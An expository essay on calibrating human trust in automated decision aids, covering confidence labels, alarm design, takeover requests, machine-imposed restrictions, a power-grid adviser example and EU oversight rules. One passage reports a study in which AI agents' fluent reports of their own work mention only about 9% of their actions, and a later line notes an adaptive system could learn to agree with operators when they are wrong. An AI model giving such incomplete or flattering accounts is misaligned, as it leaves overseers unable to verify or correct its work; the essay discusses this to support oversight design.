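McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that helped 30 instructor pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. But many of them made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

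In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed half of the students whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and told them that "somewhat" meant 60% and "highly" meant 90%. Both labels were accurate.

| Label | Right recommendations per 100 missions | Wrong recommendations per 100 missions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 87% | 74% |
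| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 91% | 64% |

The labels changed students' decisions but did not improve their accuracy overall. When the recommender's confidence was high, students accepted more of its advice, both good and bad. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a second experiment with their collision aid.

Using the numbers in the table, an operator who accepted highly confident advice and rejected the rest would be right in 65 of 100 missions (45 + 20), compared with 75 if she accepted everything. Low confidence is therefore a reason to check the advice rather than reject it. If she had time to check half of the missions thoroughly, she would find 20 of the 25 errors by checking those with less confident advice, compared with 12 or 13 by choosing missions at random.

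Engineers can grade alarms in the same way. Only 95 of the pasteurisation plant's 590 flow alarms were real, too few to justify stopping the line each time. Suppose engineers split the alarm into an urgent tone, which gives 80 real alarms and 45 false ones, and a quiet tone, which gives the other 15 real alarms and 450 false ones. Then 64% of the urgent alarms are real, enough to justify stopping the line for an hour to save a batch worth four hours of production. Only 3% of the quiet alarms are real, but that is still enough to justify a glance at the flow meter.

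All this depends on accurate labels. If advice labelled 90% likely to be right is right only 70% of the time, the operator will trust it too much and be less likely to catch its errors.

The effect of an aid also depends on whether it shows the operator the situation or a command. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed the aircraft's status and nine had a display that showed commands. Accurate information from either display helped. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display. When there is time, a display should therefore show the problem before it recommends an action.

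### Making advice cheap to check

Operators are more likely to check advice if checking is quick. In the simple model of hidden faults, cutting the cost of a check from £2 to 50p would halve the best interval between checks, from four hours to two, and halve the total hourly cost, from £1 to 50p.

A quick check must still use evidence that the automation did not produce. AI agents often report on their own work in fluent prose that may be hard to verify. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such reports mentioned about 9% of the actions the agents had carried out. A report can describe the result correctly and still give the user almost no way to find out how the agent reached it. A better interface would link each claim to a log the agent cannot edit, and would run tests the agent did not write.

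For the pump controller, a designer could calculate the flow from how fast the tank is filling and show that figure beside the flow sensor's reading, so that the operator can see whether the two agree. The calculated figure requires an additional measurement, and small disagreements between the two would cause some false alarms.

### Practice with failures

At work, operators seldom see reliable automation fail, so trainers have to stage failures in a simulator. They should include failures to warn as well as false warnings. The Air Force officers who supervised an unmanned vehicle dealt well with false alarms but often struggled when the alarm did not sound during an attack.

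Seeing failures is not enough. The students who chose vehicles in the 2024 experiment learned after every mission whether the recommender had been right. It was wrong in 50 of the 200 missions, yet they accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations. Trainers could have people practise the comparison that exposes an error, such as comparing the symbols on the graph with those on the map.

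People also need practice with the display itself. In the second of their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found that the more transparent display improved accuracy in the third block of missions but not in the first. A plant that tries out a display for one afternoon might therefore reject it too soon.

Staged failures can also mislead trainees. If a quarter of simulator sessions include a fault that happens once in ten years, trainees may come to trust the automation too little and take over when they shouldn't. Trainers should tell trainees how common each fault is and include plenty of normal runs.

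### Handing over control in time

Someone who takes over from automation has to find out what is happening before she can act sensibly. Suppose a driver is reading a message when her car alerts her to take the wheel. She may grip it within a second or two but still not know that a lorry is overtaking her. If she needs ten seconds to understand the situation, her car will have travelled about 300 metres at 110 km/h.

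Designers should give slow drivers enough time to take over, since half of all drivers need longer than the median time. The takeover request should include what the automation was doing, what it can no longer do and how soon the driver must act. A pilot taking over also needs to know how much the previous controller was correcting for. A display showing this might have helped the first officer of Lion Air Flight 610, whose corrections were too short.

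Requesting a handover earlier leads to more unnecessary requests, which drivers may learn to ignore, because a car's sensors are less certain about an obstacle 300 metres away than about one 100 metres away. If a useful handover is no longer possible, the machine should bring itself to a safe state, for example by slowing down gradually, rather than hand control to someone who has no time to respond.

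### Machines that restrict people

When a machine restricts its operator, she needs to know whether to accept the restriction or contest it. Four rules seem sensible.

| Rule | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the reason | Research on computer etiquette that Sheridan cites, which suggests users prefer to know | May teach a saboteur how to avoid detection |
| Attribute the restriction to the situation, if that is true | Falk and Kosfeld's workers gave more when the rules set a minimum than when a manager did | Explains nothing if the person really is the problem |
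| Allow an override or appeal where it is safe | Aircraft whose faulty sensors triggered protections that pilots needed to defeat | An unfit person may use it |
| Log both the restriction and the override | None directly, but nobody can count mistaken restrictions without records | Adds to surveillance |

All four rules are inferences. None of the evidence comes from operators whom a machine had scored as unreliable, so designers should test the rules before relying on them.

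The reason a controller gives must also be true. Reporting a valve problem when the real reason is that the controller has lowered its rating of the operator may avoid offending her at first. But if she finds out, she will have grounds to doubt every later message.

Operators who often appeal against mistaken restrictions may come to think that the monitor is worse than it is. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people who corrected a system's mistakes in locating objects in pictures trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who made no corrections. This happened whether or not the system improved, but not when the corrections were partly a matter of opinion. A plant could counter the effect by publishing how many restrictions turned out to be justified.

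That number is hard to calculate because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, so the log should record enough about the plant's state for engineers to replay the action in a simulator.

### An adviser for a power-grid control room

In contingency analysis, grid operators work out which equipment would exceed its limits if the grid lost any single line, generator or other component, and plan how to prevent it. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) studied an early neural network that recommends such plans. It measured how long the operator took, how many changes the plan made and how far equipment remained outside its limits. The pilot had only one participant, so it could reveal problems with the tool but not how often operators would accept bad advice.

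Suppose a control room buys a similar adviser, and its engineers know of four ways in which it goes wrong.

| Known error | What the display shows | How the operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| It cures one overload and causes another | The load on every line near its limit, before and after the plan | A separate program recalculates the power flows |
| Its record of which switches are open is out of date | The age of each switch reading, and any readings that conflict | She phones the substation |
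| The situation is unlike its training data | Low confidence, with the most similar past case | A colleague makes a plan without seeing the advice |
| It misses a problem and stays silent | When it last scanned the grid, and which parts | The separate program scans on its own schedule |

One afternoon, the display warns that if line B fails, line A will carry 120 megawatts against a limit of 100. It shows the adviser's plan only after this warning. The plan is to shift 50 megawatts of generation from one power station to another. Each megawatt shifted takes 0.5 megawatts off line A and adds 0.2 to line C, which would otherwise carry 91 megawatts against a limit of 100. The plan would reduce the load on line A to 95 megawatts but raise the load on line C to 101, which is over its limit.

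The plan would cut the total overload from 20 megawatts to 1, so it would score well on a measure that adds up the overloads, but line C would still be overloaded. The separate program shows this within seconds, and the operator adjusts the advice rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. She shifts 42 megawatts instead, which puts line A at 99 and line C at 99.4.

This check would not catch an out-of-date switch reading. The separate program does its own calculation, but if it takes its data from the same database as the adviser, both will get the same wrong answer. The operator therefore has to phone the substation when readings are old or conflict.

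The control room also needs a rule for who decides. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003) reproduces a well-known ten-level scale for dividing decisions between the operator and the computer. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it acts if the operator approves, at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, and at level 10 it ignores the operator.

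The adviser should stay at level 5, because line B has not failed and the operator has time to decide. Moving it to level 6 during busy periods, as managers may want to do, would be risky because a busy operator is the least likely to veto a bad plan in time. Protective equipment that disconnects a dangerously overloaded line should continue to act without the operator's approval. The operator can reject the adviser's plan without giving a reason at the time, and the log records the plan, her decision and the result.

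The control system also blocks everyone from switching on a line where a repair crew has logged work, and its message names the crew. If the record is wrong, the shift supervisor can lift the block after speaking to the crew. The block depends on the situation, not on anyone's score, and the log records both the block and its removal.

The company should test the adviser in a simulator with its own operators before using it on the real grid. Each of the four errors should appear several times among correct recommendations. In some sessions, operators should have only the list of overloads and the separate program. If they do as well without the adviser, the company does not need it.

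### What official guidance asks for

Kelly and colleagues wrote EUROCONTROL's voluntary guidelines to help developers of air traffic management systems design for calibrated trust, which includes justified distrust of an unreliable system. The project behind the guidelines also covered workload, teamwork, skills and recovery from failures, all of which affect whether a controller can act on her distrust.

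More recent guidance on AI, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2024, puts more weight on explanations. The agency asks developers to consider how much detail users need and when, and to indicate how reliable an output is. The grid adviser's display would fit this approach. But the experiments with students suggest that a developer could provide both explanations and confidence levels without helping anyone reject bad advice.

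Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

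The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so Article 14 could cover the grid adviser if it counts as a safety component. The list also includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, so a machine that scores its operators and takes tasks away from those with low scores could be high-risk too.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The students in the vehicle experiments knew that the recommender was imperfect and still accepted much of its wrong advice. Beyond awareness, regulators could ask for test results that show how often representative users accept right advice and reject wrong advice, with and without each safeguard. The grid company's simulator test would produce such results.

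### Calibrating trust or designing for interdependence?

Most of these designs treat the machine as fixed and try to adjust the operator's trust to match it. John Lee, who wrote the standard account of calibration with See, and Erin Chiou have since argued that this is too narrow. They think the goal should be to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person, rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. They want designers to judge designs by results for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience.

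Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw base their design method on interdependence, the ways in which people and machines need or can help each other. Designers using it go through a job step by step and ask who can do each step, who could help and what the helper would need to know. They then make sure that each partner can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

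This approach would give the grid adviser different features. The adviser can compare thousands of plans, but it has no information about a storm approaching the second power station. With a purely advisory display, the operator can only reject its plan and make her own. A responsive adviser would let her rule out that station and would then offer a new plan. It could also prompt her for information about an old switch reading before recommending anything. The operator and adviser might perform better together even if her trust in it stayed the same.

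Chiou's hospital experiments give this idea some support, since joint scores rose when people and the automated agent could hand over staff without waiting for a request. But a system that adapts to its operator is harder for her to predict and for a regulator to test, because it may behave differently with each person. It could also learn to agree with her when she is wrong.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Interdependence is the better guide to which features to build, because it shows what each partner lacks. But the operator still has to decide whether to use the new plan when it appears, and a responsive adviser has not helped her if following its plan leads to an overload. Designers who start from interdependence should therefore also measure how often operators accept good plans and reject bad ones.
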